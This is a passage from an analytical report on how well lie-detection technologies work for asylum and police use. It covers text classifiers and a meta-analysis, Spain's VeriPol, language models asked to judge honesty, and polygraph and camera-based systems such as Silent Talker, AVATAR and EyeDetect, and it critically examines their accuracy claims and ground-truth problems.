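The outcome of a case is an even worse label, because the Board may believe an applicant and still find no sufficient risk on return. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that in 41.5% of cases the outcome contradicted the credibility finding or there was no such finding. The counts in their chart point to about 83 of 273 cases, or 30%. Since 83 is 41.5% of 200, the number of test cases, they may have divided by the wrong total.

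The lower figure still supports their warning against using outcomes as a substitute for credibility findings. The Board upheld 199 refusals. It had assessed the applicant's credibility positively in 27 of them and had made no credibility assessment in another 40. A developer who labelled every refused applicant "not credible" would therefore misstate the Board's view in 67 of the 199 cases, about a third.

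The archive is also a selected sample, because the Board hears cases that the Danish Immigration Service has already rejected. A model trained on the Board's decisions would therefore have no examples of people whom the Service accepted.

### Whether asylum claims have any ground truth

The objection by Hertz and colleagues in the Verfassungsblog article, that refugee decisions offer no ground truth, rests on how arbitrarily decision-makers differ. That reason rules out past decisions as a standard, but not other evidence. A stronger version of the argument has to rule out both:

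1. To validate a system that detects lying in asylum claims, researchers need to know which claimants lied, and their knowledge must not come from the decisions.
2. Past decisions cannot tell them, because they record what adjudicators believed.
3. Outside evidence cannot tell them either. The events happened in another country, often in secret, and the persecutors may hold the records.
4. Later events do not reveal the truth. Accepted claimants stay, and nobody has much reason to reopen their cases. Refused claimants may disappear from view after they return, and even if they come to no harm, their account of the past may have been true.
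5. Researchers therefore have no ground truth for asylum claims.

The need for independent knowledge is hard to dispute, and the wide differences between adjudicators support the point about past decisions. But the claims about outside evidence and later events have exceptions, such as the Danish case in which fingerprint records contradicted a Somali woman's account of her journey.

Criminal justice offers a useful comparison. Until 1989, no convicted prisoner had proved their innocence with a DNA test, and someone could have argued that nobody would ever know whether most disputed verdicts were right. Kassin and colleagues list four ways in which investigators have since proved confessions false:

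- There was no crime, for example because the supposed murder victim is alive.
- The person who confessed could not physically have committed it.
- Evidence identifies the real culprit.
- Forensic tests such as DNA exclude the person who confessed.

Similar evidence could settle some facts in asylum claims, as three invented cases show.

A woman says that the boy travelling with her is her son, and a DNA test shows that she is not his biological mother. Her statement is false in the biological sense, but he may be her dead sister's child, whom she has raised and thinks of as her son. A match would have confirmed their relationship, but not any claim that someone had threatened them.

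Suppose a man says the secret police held him for a year. After the government falls, a prison register turns up with his name and dates in it. This is strong evidence that he told the truth about his detention. If his name were missing, that would be much weaker evidence against him, because a secret prison may not have registered everyone.

A man says that soldiers killed his brother, who is later found alive. His statement was false, but he may have believed it, perhaps because a neighbour told him so.

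These cases show that some ground truth exists in asylum, but it is limited. Outside proof usually settles a single fact, not a whole account, and it may show that a statement was false without showing that the speaker knew it was. Even complete knowledge of the past would not be enough to validate a system that judges credibility in the legal sense, because legal credibility depends on the evidence available.

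Checkable claims are also unlikely to be typical. A man held in a large state prison is more likely to appear in a register than one held in a militia's basement. Kassin and colleagues describe a similar problem with false confessions, where the known cases are an unknown fraction of the total.

The search for proof can also depend on the result of the system being tested, as it does with polygraph confessions. Suppose a system flags two thirds of the claimants who are lying, and officials then investigate flagged files more closely. If a lie in a flagged file is three times as likely to be discovered as one in an unflagged file, then by the same formula the system will seem to have caught 86% of the liars.

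To avoid this in polygraph research, the National Research Council suggested filing the test results away without acting on them and establishing the truth in the same way for everyone. An asylum authority could do something similar by drawing claims at random, hiding the system's scores from officials, and having a separate team look equally hard for evidence on each claim. The team could not ask the claimant's government, because that might endanger the claimant or relatives still at home.

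Such a study would be slow. If the team could settle an important fact in 5% of claims, it would need 2,000 claims to obtain 100 usable cases. The team could then estimate how well the system judged statements about matters that leave records, such as family relationships or travel, but not whether it would be equally accurate about a beating in a cell with no witnesses.

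## Reading the accuracy studies of systems that judge text

Most researchers who build text classifiers use statements such as hotel reviews, opinions written on request and stories from online volunteers, which are much easier to collect than asylum claims known to be true or false. The accuracy they report is often far above the 54% that people average when judging whether strangers are lying. To know whether a classifier would be as accurate in an asylum office, a reader has to find out how the researchers trained it and what they tested it on.

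### Building and testing a classifier

A simple classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Take one for robbery reports, with invented weights. Every report starts at −0.5, the word "insurance" adds 1.2, and the mention of a number plate subtracts 1.5. The classifier then converts the total score into a probability:

probability that the report is false = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A report that mentions insurance but no number plate scores 0.7, which gives a probability of 67%. If it also mentions the getaway car's number plate, the score falls to −0.8 and the probability to 31%.

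During training, software adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Larger models called transformers also use context. They first learn from ordinary text, and researchers then fine-tune them by continuing to train them on labelled lies and truths. With the largest language models, researchers usually skip fine-tuning and describe the task in a prompt.

There are four common ways to test a trained classifier. With 1,000 labelled statements, researchers can:

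- test it on the same 1,000 statements it learned from, so that a model that had merely memorised the labels would score 100%;
- train it on 800 statements and test it on the other 200, called a hold-out set;
- divide the statements into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until every group has been the test group, and average the results (cross-validation);
- test it on a different dataset, which someone else may have collected from other people.

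Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 research reports describing 6,136 models. Reassuringly, researchers tested only 29 of the models on the data used to train them. They used cross-validation for 47% and a hold-out set for 26%. Both methods guard against memorisation, but the training and test statements still come from the same collection and share its peculiarities. Researchers tested only 23.96% of the models on a different dataset.

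### A shortcut in the hotel reviews

Hotel reviews are the most frequently reused statements in this research, appearing in 74 of the 289 reports. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) cites an accuracy of 89.8% for a classifier that Ott and colleagues built on such reviews.

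A classifier can do well on this collection by recognising which website a review came from. Suppose 80% of TripAdvisor reviewers end with a tip for other travellers, as is customary on the site, but only 30% of the paid writers do. A classifier that treats every review with a tip as genuine will correctly label 80% of the genuine reviews and 70% of the fakes, or 75% overall. Cross-validation would not reveal the problem, because the same difference appears in every group of reviews.

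A hotel owner might then post fake reviews on TripAdvisor and copy the custom of ending with a tip. If 80% of these fakes do so, the classifier wrongly accepts 80% of them, and its overall accuracy falls to 50%. The classifier had learned to tell two groups of writers apart, which helped it detect fakes only while one group wrote all of them.

These numbers are invented, but Loconte and colleagues warn that the difference in origin may have inflated the reported accuracy of models that used the real collection. Researchers could prevent this by collecting both genuine and fake reviews from each website.

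The same thing could easily happen with asylum claims. If a developer obtained true accounts from refugee lawyers and false ones from a government fraud unit, a classifier could score very well by recognising how lawyers write. It would then probably label true accounts from claimants without lawyers as false.

### What the average of 74.4% covers

Loconte and colleagues pooled the 3,653 models for which they had enough information. They estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. This interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual results vary much more. If those results follow a bell curve on the scale used for the analysis, the published spread implies that about two thirds of them fall between 54% and 88%.

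The average also covers very different tasks. It includes 120 reports on fake reviews and 24 on email or text-message spam. Only 46 focus on accounts of past events, which are the closest of these to testimony.

The review then estimated how accuracy varies with each feature of a study, holding the others constant. These estimates average over the mix of studies in the review, so the differences between them are more informative than the individual estimates.

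| Feature of the study | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers could verify which statements were true | 82.2% |
| Researchers told people to lie but could not verify what they wrote | 87.9% |
| Researchers inferred the truth from a plausible proxy, such as a court decision | 77.0% |
| Offline experiment | 62.0% |
| Online experiment | 80.5% |
| Simple statistical model | 79.9% |
| Transformer | 83.4% |
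| Large language model | 78.7% |
| Tested by cross-validation | 81.1% |
| Tested on a different dataset | 76.4% |

Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers assigned people to lie but could not check the statements than when they could check them. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to lie may make lies easier to tell from truths than they are in real life. Only 12.46% of the reports relied on truth that was clear and verifiable throughout.

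For the weakest labels, such as those based on a reader's impression, the predicted accuracy is 12.8%. This can't be a realistic estimate of how well such classifiers work, since reversing all their answers would make them 87% accurate. Nearly all the studies with these labels used material found online, so the analysis could not properly separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. Other estimates in the table may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

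The large gap between offline and online experiments matters for asylum, because offline experiments include face-to-face interviews. One possible reason is that systems in online studies have more statements to learn from, typically about 1,000 compared with fewer than 300 offline. The 62.0% figure is also very uncertain, with an interval from 45% to 76%.

Testing on a different dataset lowers accuracy by 4.7 points on average, but the second dataset may be similar to the first, such as another set of reviews, and some failures are much worse than the average. Loconte and colleagues cite studies in which a model that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about what people intended to do. In other work, some cues carried over between topics in the same language but not between languages. A classifier trained on English stories and used on interpreted asylum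 testimony would face a change of both topic and language.

### Whether accuracy has reached a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues argue that lies can be detected from words with at most 70% to 75% accuracy. Their main evidence is that very different methods reach similar results. People who score statements by hand for signs of real memories are right about 70% of the time. Interviews designed to make lying harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Twenty-five years of progress in computing has made little difference. Using embeddings to represent a text's meaning improves accuracy by only 1.5 points over counting linguistic features.

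However, 74.4% is an average, which cannot by itself establish a ceiling. By the calculation above, about half of all results would be higher than 74.4%, and one in six would be higher than 88%. A true ceiling at 75% would mean that the higher results come from shortcuts, bad labels or luck. Some probably do, as the hotel reviews suggest, but the meta-analysis does not show that all do. The agreement with hand scoring is also weak evidence, because researchers have often tested those methods on the same small samples they used to develop them, so both averages could be inflated and agree by coincidence.

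The data better support the narrower claim that new algorithms add little when researchers keep using the same kinds of statements. After the analysis accounted for the features in the table, 87% of the remaining variability came from differences between datasets and only 13% from differences between reports. A team that applies the latest model to an old dataset is therefore unlikely to see much improvement, though a new kind of evidence might still improve results a lot.

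### Whether the models beat people

Even if 75% is the limit, it is much better than 54%. Loconte and colleagues therefore call computational methods the best available alternative to unaided judgment, which is poor even among confident professionals. A model can combine many cues, learn from new data and process thousands of statements, while hand scoring takes a lot of work. They also cite experiments in which letting people overrule an accurate model made the results worse.

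This is a strong argument against trusting intuition, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Researchers had usually trained the models on hundreds of labelled statements from the same collection they used for testing, while the people had typically judged strangers without any such preparation. When Verschuere and colleagues had people rate only how detailed each statement was, accuracy reached 65% to 67% in two studies without any machine learning. An adjudicator can also ask follow-up questions and compare the answers with documents. To show that software improves asylum decisions, researchers would have to compare it with an adjudicator who has the whole file.

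Loconte and colleagues prefer simple, explainable models for high-stakes decisions when complicated ones are hardly more accurate. They also suggest using software to count cues grounded in theory, such as details, rather than to give a verdict.

### VeriPol

VeriPol, the Spanish police tool for detecting false robbery reports, avoided a common weakness of laboratory research by using real documents from the setting it was meant for. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues trained it on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 labelled true and 588 labelled false. An officer with long experience of interrogation and lie detection spent two years reviewing and labelling them.

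VeriPol agreed with one officer's labels more than 91% of the time. It was also over 15% more accurate than expert officers on the same reports. But both comparisons treat that officer's labels as the truth. If he mistakenly believed that victims who remember little are usually lying, VeriPol could learn his mistake and score higher by repeating it.

The officer's review also removed many reports whose status was uncertain. This probably made the remaining labels more reliable, but it made the test easier than police work. If VeriPol were right about 91% of the clear reports and 60% of the unclear ones, and 40% of reports were unclear, its overall accuracy would be 79%. The 60% and 40% figures are invented, since nobody can measure accuracy on reports that were left out.

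Civio reports that the words "lawyer", "insurance" and "barely" made VeriPol more likely to classify a report as false, while "bus", "beard" and "number plate" made it more likely to classify one as true. People who invent robberies to claim insurance may well mention insurance, but so may real victims who need a police report for their insurer.

VeriPol also analysed the officer's wording rather than the victim's. AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* quotes an officer saying that police never strictly transcribe what a complainant says. Officers' training included how to write in a way the software could process. A victim could therefore give a detailed account and still receive a high score for lying because a hurried officer had summarised it in three lines.

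Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues found that police in some parts of Spain detected many more false reports than police in others. The team's experts attributed this to differences in police skill and priorities, not in how often people lied. The team therefore removed the names of provinces and regions from the text so that VeriPol would not use location as a shortcut for judging whether a report was false. But a local expression, or a phrase that officers at one station habitually used, might still have revealed the location.

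#### How many reports were false

Police had proved only 3.98% of the robbery reports from 2015 to be false. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues thought the real share could be far higher, because about 81% of cases remained open and the most successful police department had found 57.68% of its reports to be false. They based a rough national estimate of 57% on that department's figure. But a case can remain open because the robber got away, and that department may be unusual in the reports it receives or in how it questions people.

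How people should interpret a flag depends greatly on the share of all reports that are false. According to AlgorithmWatch, VeriPol wrongly flagged 5 in 100 true reports in its training data and missed 11 in 100 false ones. At those rates, if 57% of all reports were false, 96% of flagged reports would be false. If only 3.98% of all reports were false, 42% of flagged reports would be false, and most of the people VeriPol flagged would be real victims.

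The error rates also allow a rough check on the 57%. If a share *b* of reports is false, VeriPol should flag

0.89*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*)

of them, which is 53% when *b* is 0.57. But an interior ministry source told AlgorithmWatch that it flagged about one in 20. This is what the formula predicts if no reports are false at all.

Some of the reports were false, since police opened cases against 2,338 of the 49,702 complainants whose reports VeriPol processed in 2019. Perhaps the police used a stricter cut-off than the researchers had, or VeriPol performed differently on the pickpocketing and purse-snatching complaints it also handled. The source may also have confused flagged reports with opened cases, which also made up about one in 20 reports. These figures are hard to reconcile with both the published error rates and the 57% estimate.

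#### The pilot and the withdrawal

The strongest evidence for VeriPol came from a pilot in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017. Civio reports that 83.54% of the people whose reports VeriPol flagged eventually confessed to lying. In June of earlier years, police had detected an average of only 3.33 false reports in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga, according to Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text*.

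If the confessions were true, most of the flags were correct. But the police obtained the confessions by questioning people after VeriPol had flagged their reports, so the pilot has the same weakness as polygraph studies that rely on confessions. It doesn't show how many liars VeriPol missed, and extra questioning alone might have exposed more false reports than in earlier years. To separate VeriPol's effect from that of the extra questioning, police could have questioned a random sample of complainants in the same way, without knowing VeriPol's results.

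By 2022, police use had fallen to 3,762 complaints, less than a tenth of the 2019 figure, according to Civio, which cites researchers at the University of Valencia. Officers told AlgorithmWatch that many had not received proper training, and some found the system inaccurate.

The Valencia researchers reviewed three Spanish predictive tools. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes VeriPol as the one with the least available information. The researchers could not verify its claimed results. They also suspected that it might be unfair to people with a weaker command of the language, but had no data to test this.

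The interior ministry told Civio that the police abandoned VeriPol in October 2024 because it was not valid in judicial proceedings. The University of Oxford (2025) instead links the withdrawal to changes in EU regulation. Both explanations could be true, as the EU had published its AI regulation three months earlier. Neither the ministry nor the university cited a new police test that found VeriPol inaccurate.

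### Asking a language model for a verdict

Developers can now ask a general language model to judge honesty instead of building a system from thousands of labelled reports. Michigan State University (2025) describes 12 experiments in which more than 19,000 AI "participants" judged whether people in recordings were lying. The researchers gave the participants different personas, but all of them were the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The large number of participants therefore makes the results for that model more precise but does not show how other models would perform.

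The model was most accurate, at 57.7%, when judging people describing their feelings about friends, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*. It classified 71.7% of those statements as true. When it judged people questioned about cheating, it labelled more than three quarters of them as liars. In one experiment it correctly identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. Flagging people at random at the same overall rate would have caught almost as many lies.

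Such a strong tendency to see lies makes a system very inaccurate when most people are honest. In one test with a realistic share of liars, accuracy fell to 15.9%. Human judges are usually right about these interviews more than 70% of the time.

In August 2026, Markowitz and Levine tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models' overall accuracy was 54.6%. Every prompt described one of seven theories of deception, so even the prompts without passages from the research literature gave the models some guidance.

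Accuracy ranged from 50.9% to 58.8% depending on the theory. But 416 of the 700 statements were true, so answering "truthful" every time would have scored 59.4%, more than the models achieved with any of the theories. Averaging the accuracy for truths and the accuracy for lies removes this advantage, because a system that always gives the same answer then scores 50%.

| Theory in the prompt | Overall accuracy | Truths recognised | Lies recognised | Average of the two |
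| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Details and complications | 58.8% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 60% |
| Truth-default theory | 57.9% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 51% |
| Verifiability approach | 55.2% | 39.4% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Leakage | 53.2% | 57.6% | 46.9% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 53.2% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 52% |
| Information manipulation theory | 52.7% | 67.6% | 31.0% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 50.9% | 58.3% | 40.1% | 49% |

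Truth-default theory drops from second place to little better than chance. The two approaches that concentrate on details do best, which fits the research on human judges. But much of their success came from the hotel reviews, where models with no passages to consult got about 71% right with either approach. The models may have detected signs that the paid writers had never stayed at the hotel, or a difference between the two websites. For opinions about friends, where the true and false statements did not come from different websites, six of the seven theories gave an accuracy between 50% and 54%.

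Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models, but it was also the most likely to judge a statement true. Because most of the statements were true, its higher accuracy may come partly from that tendency rather than from a better ability to tell lies from truths.

Markowitz and Levine cite better results from Miah and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-4o reached almost 80% accuracy on courtroom transcripts and that including labelled examples in the prompt helped. But the labels in that collection come largely from trial outcomes and are correlated with the speaker's sex, so the examples could also teach a model to predict verdicts or rely on the speaker's sex instead of detecting deception.

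None of the five models in these two studies was among the strongest available by the end of 2026. Their scores are good evidence against relying on those models, but they cannot show how well the strongest models would do.

### What better models could change

Some of these failures come from the model's limited ability. A model that labels most nervous students as cheats is misusing the evidence, and a newer one might not. A stronger model could also keep track of who was where in a long interview, or know enough to notice that a described bus route does not exist, which is evidence a word-counting classifier never had.

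Other failures are limits of signal, which arise when liars and truthful people say the same things. Suppose 100 people give identical reports that someone robbed them from behind and that they saw nothing, and 60 of them are telling the truth. The best possible reader will believe all of them and be right 60 times. A better model can't raise that number, but more evidence might, such as camera footage or the answer to a follow-up question.

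If 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a perfect lie detector will appear to be 90% accurate. A system that scores 97% on the same data must be reproducing some of the labeller's mistakes, unless it was lucky. An unusually high score can therefore be a reason to examine the labels.

Weak signals, small datasets or bad labels would each explain the flat results of the past 25 years, so the results do not settle which of these limits matters most. Loconte and colleagues propose combining existing collections into one large multilingual corpus and training a general model of deception on it. This could help with skill and with small samples. But if the corpus included the hotel reviews unchanged, the new model could learn the same shortcut.

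Another of their proposals, to freeze a model, publish an analysis plan and then test the model on newly collected statements, would be more informative. New statements are especially important for language models, whose training data may have included the old collections and their labels. Participants should also have access to the tools that real liars have. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that rewriting a false statement with a language model can be enough to defeat a classifier.

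## Testing systems that read the face, voice and body

The main appeal of systems that measure the body is that liars have much less control over their pulse or pupil size than over the wording of a false statement, which they can ask a language model to rewrite. Researchers have studied the polygraph far more than any of its successors, and many of the objections to it apply to the newer systems too.

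### How a polygraph test works

The usual polygraph test is the comparison-question test. It compares a person's reactions to a relevant question, such as "Did you take the money?", with their reactions to a comparison (or control) question about past lies. Verschuere explains that examiners steer people into denying ever telling an important lie by hinting that a yes would make them look guilty. Nearly everyone has told one, so an innocent person should feel uneasy about that denial and calmer about the money, while a thief should react more strongly to the question about the money.

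The test assumes that an innocent person worries less about a false accusation than about an old lie. Verschuere regards this assumption as the test's most serious weakness, because anyone can see which question matters.

MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, whom New Jersey police accused of a knifepoint robbery in 2006. He offered to take a polygraph test to clear his name, but his mother died days before it, and he failed. At his trial, the police lieutenant who had tested him called the device a reliable "truth indicator", and the jury convicted him. He served more than three years before an appeals court threw out the conviction, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes. Grief or fear of prison may have caused his reactions, but the polygraph could not distinguish either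 from guilt.

The concealed-information test looks for recognition instead of lying. Suppose a thief took a green envelope, and the police have kept its colour secret. The examiner asks whether the envelope was white, brown, blue, green or yellow, and the suspect says no each time. Someone who doesn't know the answer has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to green. With six independent questions like this, the chance of reacting most strongly to the right answer every time is

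(1/5)⁶ = 1/15,625.

This protects innocent people much better, provided they haven't learned the details from the police or the news. It also works only if the thief noticed and remembered those details. After the death of the psychologist David Lykken, a prominent critic of polygraph testing, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that evidence supports using the polygraph to look for such "guilty knowledge" when investigating specific incidents.

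The concealed-information test would rarely help in an asylum case, because claimants openly say what they know. A former prisoner and someone who had only read about the prison would both recognise its name.

### What the National Research Council found

The National Research Council based its 2003 estimate of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, and most of the studies used mock crimes. It concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people who have not learned how to beat them. It also thought the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in real investigations.

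Screening employees is harder because the examiner doesn't know what someone may have done and has to ask a general question, such as whether they ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who have both been slightly indiscreet about work may disagree about whether that counts, and may react differently to the question. Screening job applicants also requires predicting future behaviour from past behaviour. The Council found no explicit theory of how, for example, past drug use would predict that someone would later reveal secrets.

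The Council also calculated what would happen if an agency screened 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a test more accurate than the evidence supported. To catch eight of the spies, the agency would have to fail about 1,600 loyal employees. If it made the test lenient enough to fail only 39 loyal employees, eight spies would pass. The Council advised federal agencies not to rely on the polygraph to screen staff. According to FAS's *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, the Department of Energy later stopped general polygraph screening of staff and applicants without specific cause, but did not abandon the test altogether.

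People can also deliberately change every signal that the polygraph records. Someone who bites their tongue during the comparison questions may react more strongly to them, which makes the reaction to the relevant question look small. The Council found that such countermeasures can work in some laboratory conditions, but it could not tell whether a trained examiner would notice them. Spies have more reason than most people to practise countermeasures, so a test meant to catch spies may work worst on them.

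Defenders of the polygraph say that laboratory studies underestimate its accuracy because people with more to lose react more strongly. The Council found no clear evidence for this. The later meta-analysis by Honts and colleagues provides some evidence, subject to the doubts about confessions discussed earlier. Another defence, quoted by The Intercept (2023), is that nobody could tell liars from truthful people by their bodies if lying and bodily changes were unrelated. That is correct, but liars need only react more strongly on average for the two to be related, so the test can still make many mistakes. In 2024 Verschuere reached a conclusion close to the Council's, that the polygraph is better than chance but often wrong, especially about people telling the truth.

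### Why a better sensor would not help much

The polygraph's central problem is that arousal has many causes besides lying, and this may affect some truthful people more than others. The Council cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. Many asylum claimants fit both descriptions.

Suppose lying raises some bodily reading by 1 unit on average. Other causes make the reading vary between people, with a standard deviation of 1, and the sensor adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The separation between liars and truth-tellers is then

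*d* = 1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89,

which allows at most 67% accuracy when half the people are lying. A perfect sensor would raise *d* to 1 and accuracy to 69%. Nearly all the remaining mistakes come from the other causes, which the perfect sensor records just as faithfully as it records lying.

Software could do better if it found a pattern that appears when people lie but not when they are merely frightened. Developers of the newer systems hope machine learning will find such patterns.

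### Silent Talker and the border pilot

| System | What it measures | Assumed effect of lying | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent Talker | About 40 movements, mostly of the face and head | Mental effort, or pleasure at fooling someone | Up to about 80% in its developers' studies |
| AVATAR kiosk | Face, body language and voice | Stress and changes in behaviour | About 85%, according to the company selling it |
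| EyeDetect | Pupil size and eye movements | Mental effort | About 85%, according to its maker |
| Layered Voice Analysis | Pitch, intonation and rhythm | Changes in psychological state | No better than chance in independent studies |

Janet Rothwell, a doctoral student in Manchester, trained the first version of Silent Talker in the early 2000s on a few dozen clips of people answering questions about a staged theft. She told MIT Technology Review that it never exceeded 80% accuracy while she worked on it and failed when someone wore glasses. Jim O'Shea, who later led its development, said of psychological theory, "We don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one." The software instead learns from examples which combinations of movements liars share.

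This approach requires a large and varied set of examples, which Silent Talker did not have. For a 2018 paper, its developers trained it on 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no black or Hispanic participants. The suitcase experiment that Communications of the ACM describes was larger, and three machine-learning methods reached 72% to 78% accuracy using Silent Talker's measurements. Eye movements alone gave the best result. But the researchers trained the systems on 80 of the 100 interviews, leaving only 20 for testing. If a system is right about 15 of 20 people, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 53% to 89%.

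In another study, the team filmed 80 women in Tanzania taking an online course about HIV treatment and used the software to predict which of them would pass a short test afterwards. It was right 80% of the time. If facial movements also show whether someone understands what they are hearing, a lie detector based on those movements might flag a claimant who is simply confused by a badly translated question. Researchers could check this by testing the detector on truthful people who find the questions hard to follow.

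The EU nevertheless gave €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a project that tested technology derived from Silent Talker on volunteers at EU borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The European Commission called the project a "success story" in October 2018. After activists and politicians objected, a spokesperson described it as purely theoretical research, and one of its organisers said the lie detector might not be in the final design.

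A pilot with volunteers can show whether the equipment works at a border crossing, but it can show whether the software detects liars only if some of the volunteers lie and someone records which ones. Even then, the volunteers do not risk being turned away, as real travellers do.

Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, makes a more basic objection. Software may become better than people at reading facial expressions, he says, but that would not show that expressions reveal deception. The company replied that such criticism was "not relevant" to Silent Talker, and that it had tested hundreds of people, some of them in confidential commercial work. Confidential results cannot replace a replication because outsiders cannot check them.

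### AVATAR and the eye-tracking tests

Researchers at the University of Arizona developed AVATAR with US government money and tested it in American airports. Travellers answer questions at a kiosk, which gives each a credibility score. In 2019 the researchers started a company, Discern Science, to sell a similar kiosk. According to MIT Technology Review, as of 2020 nobody had independently replicated the company's claimed accuracy of roughly 85%.

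The company has also made inconsistent claims about its product. Judee Burgoon, one of its researchers, said that systems like AVATAR cannot directly measure deceit and that anyone selling a "straight-out lie detector" is a charlatan. But the company's website said its algorithms had been "scientifically proven" to detect deception more reliably than any alternative. If the score is meant only to select travellers for closer inspection, the company still has to show that inspecting them finds more than inspecting travellers chosen some other way.

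EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, shows questions on a screen while infrared cameras record the person's eyes. Its premise is that lying takes mental effort, which widens the pupils. Pupils can also widen when someone works through a question in a second language or tries to recall something that happened years ago. Converus cited studies with samples of up to 150 people, and its president said the company had trained the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of interviews, which are useful only if someone knows which people lied in them.

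Charles Honts, whose research supports the polygraph, sat on the company's advisory board but did not use EyeDetect himself. He told MIT Technology Review that most of the data came from a single laboratory and that he would not want to use the system in the field until others had replicated the results. He said there was almost no support for the kind of facial-movement analysis that AVATAR and Silent Talker use.

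The US military has since run its own tests of EyeDetect. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency produced "mixed results". The Pentagon then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new scoring algorithm and planned a field trial by Texas A&M University on questions relevant to the Texas–Mexico border. Testing a different population is sensible, but a new algorithm can help only if the eye measurements contain information about deception.

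Neuro-ID, a Montana company, scores people filling in online applications by how they type and move the mouse. A slow, wandering cursor near the box for household income lowers the score, although an honest applicant whose pay varies from month to month may also hesitate there. Unlike most companies in this market, Neuro-ID has results from actual use. Among 20,000 applications to one e-commerce site, fewer than half of the people with the very lowest scores were fraudulent, and only 10% of those with scores from 20 to 30 were a fraud risk. These results suggest that the score contains some information about fraud, but a shop that rejected everyone with a score of 30 or less would turn away many honest customers.

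### Voice stress analysis

Voice stress analysis has the clearest record of failure among these technologies. Verschuere writes that studies of Layered Voice Analysis consistently find it no better than tossing a coin. Nemesysco, the Israeli company that sells it, cites a study on its website that supposedly shows the software's potential for detecting deception. The company omits that the same study found the software's built-in lie detector performed at chance level.

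*Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) describes a 2008 report on deception detection by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department. The panel called voice stress analysis "useless" and joked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil could also persuade people to tell the truth and would be much cheaper.

Some police officers say a lie-detection machine works because suspects confess. But the National Research Council found no evidence that a real polygraph produces more confessions than an inert machine that people believe is a polygraph. Users may therefore honestly report good results from a device that measures nothing relevant to deception.

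### Micro-expressions and the airport trial

Paul Ekman, who helped propose the leakage theory, also championed micro-expressions, which most experts in the 2023 survey considered poorly supported. MIT Technology Review reports that he kept research data secret on grounds of national security, which makes his claims hard to check. The Department of Homeland Security planned an AI system, Future Attribute Screening Technology, to look for criminal tendencies in people's eye and body movements, but ended the programme in 2011. Researchers who had worked on classified projects said officials could not agree on whether to rely on micro-expressions.

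More recent experiments with automated face analysis have had some success. Julia Hirschberg and colleagues at Columbia University used clips of 28 television guests playing a game in which they either described a hidden object truthfully or made one up. Their model, which combined facial expressions with features of speech, was right 73% of the time. But entertainers bluffing to amuse an audience may behave very differently from travellers or refugees, and the model may have learned from their speech that invented objects sound odder than real ones.

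The largest field trial of behaviour-spotting used people instead of software. Officers in the American airport programme mentioned earlier, Screening Passengers by Observation Technique (SPOT), looked for 92 signs such as excessive fidgeting. The programme drew partly on the work of Ekman, who defended it by citing an unpublished study in which the people SPOT identified were fifty times more likely than randomly chosen passengers to be wanted felons or smugglers.

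Verschuere points out that random selection is the wrong comparison for the fifty-times figure, because any experienced officer would notice a passenger who was drunk, aggressive or travelling alone with nappies. To measure what SPOT added, researchers would have to compare its officers with equally experienced and motivated officers who had not learned the 92 signs.

It is also hard to tell from the figure how many of the people stopped were innocent. If one passenger in 50,000 were a felon or smuggler (an invented rate), fifty times that rate would be one in 1,000, and the other 999 people stopped would have done nothing wrong. The government created SPOT to find terrorists, so its defenders could count every smuggler it caught as a success and excuse every one it missed as outside its purpose.

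The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the available evidence did not support using behavioural signs to identify people who might threaten aviation security. Camera-based software might still work, since it can track 92 signs more easily than an officer watching a queue, but it would face the same problem if few of those signs were related to intent.

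### The Pentagon's new polygraph

Stanciuc reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs federal background checks, requested $6.42 million for 2027 for Polygraph Next, the Pentagon's contactless polygraph. It also requested between $5.65 million and $6.45 million for each of the next four years, for a total of $30.3 million. The agency would use the tools to vet staff and look for insider threats. Most of this is screening, the use for which the evidence is weakest.

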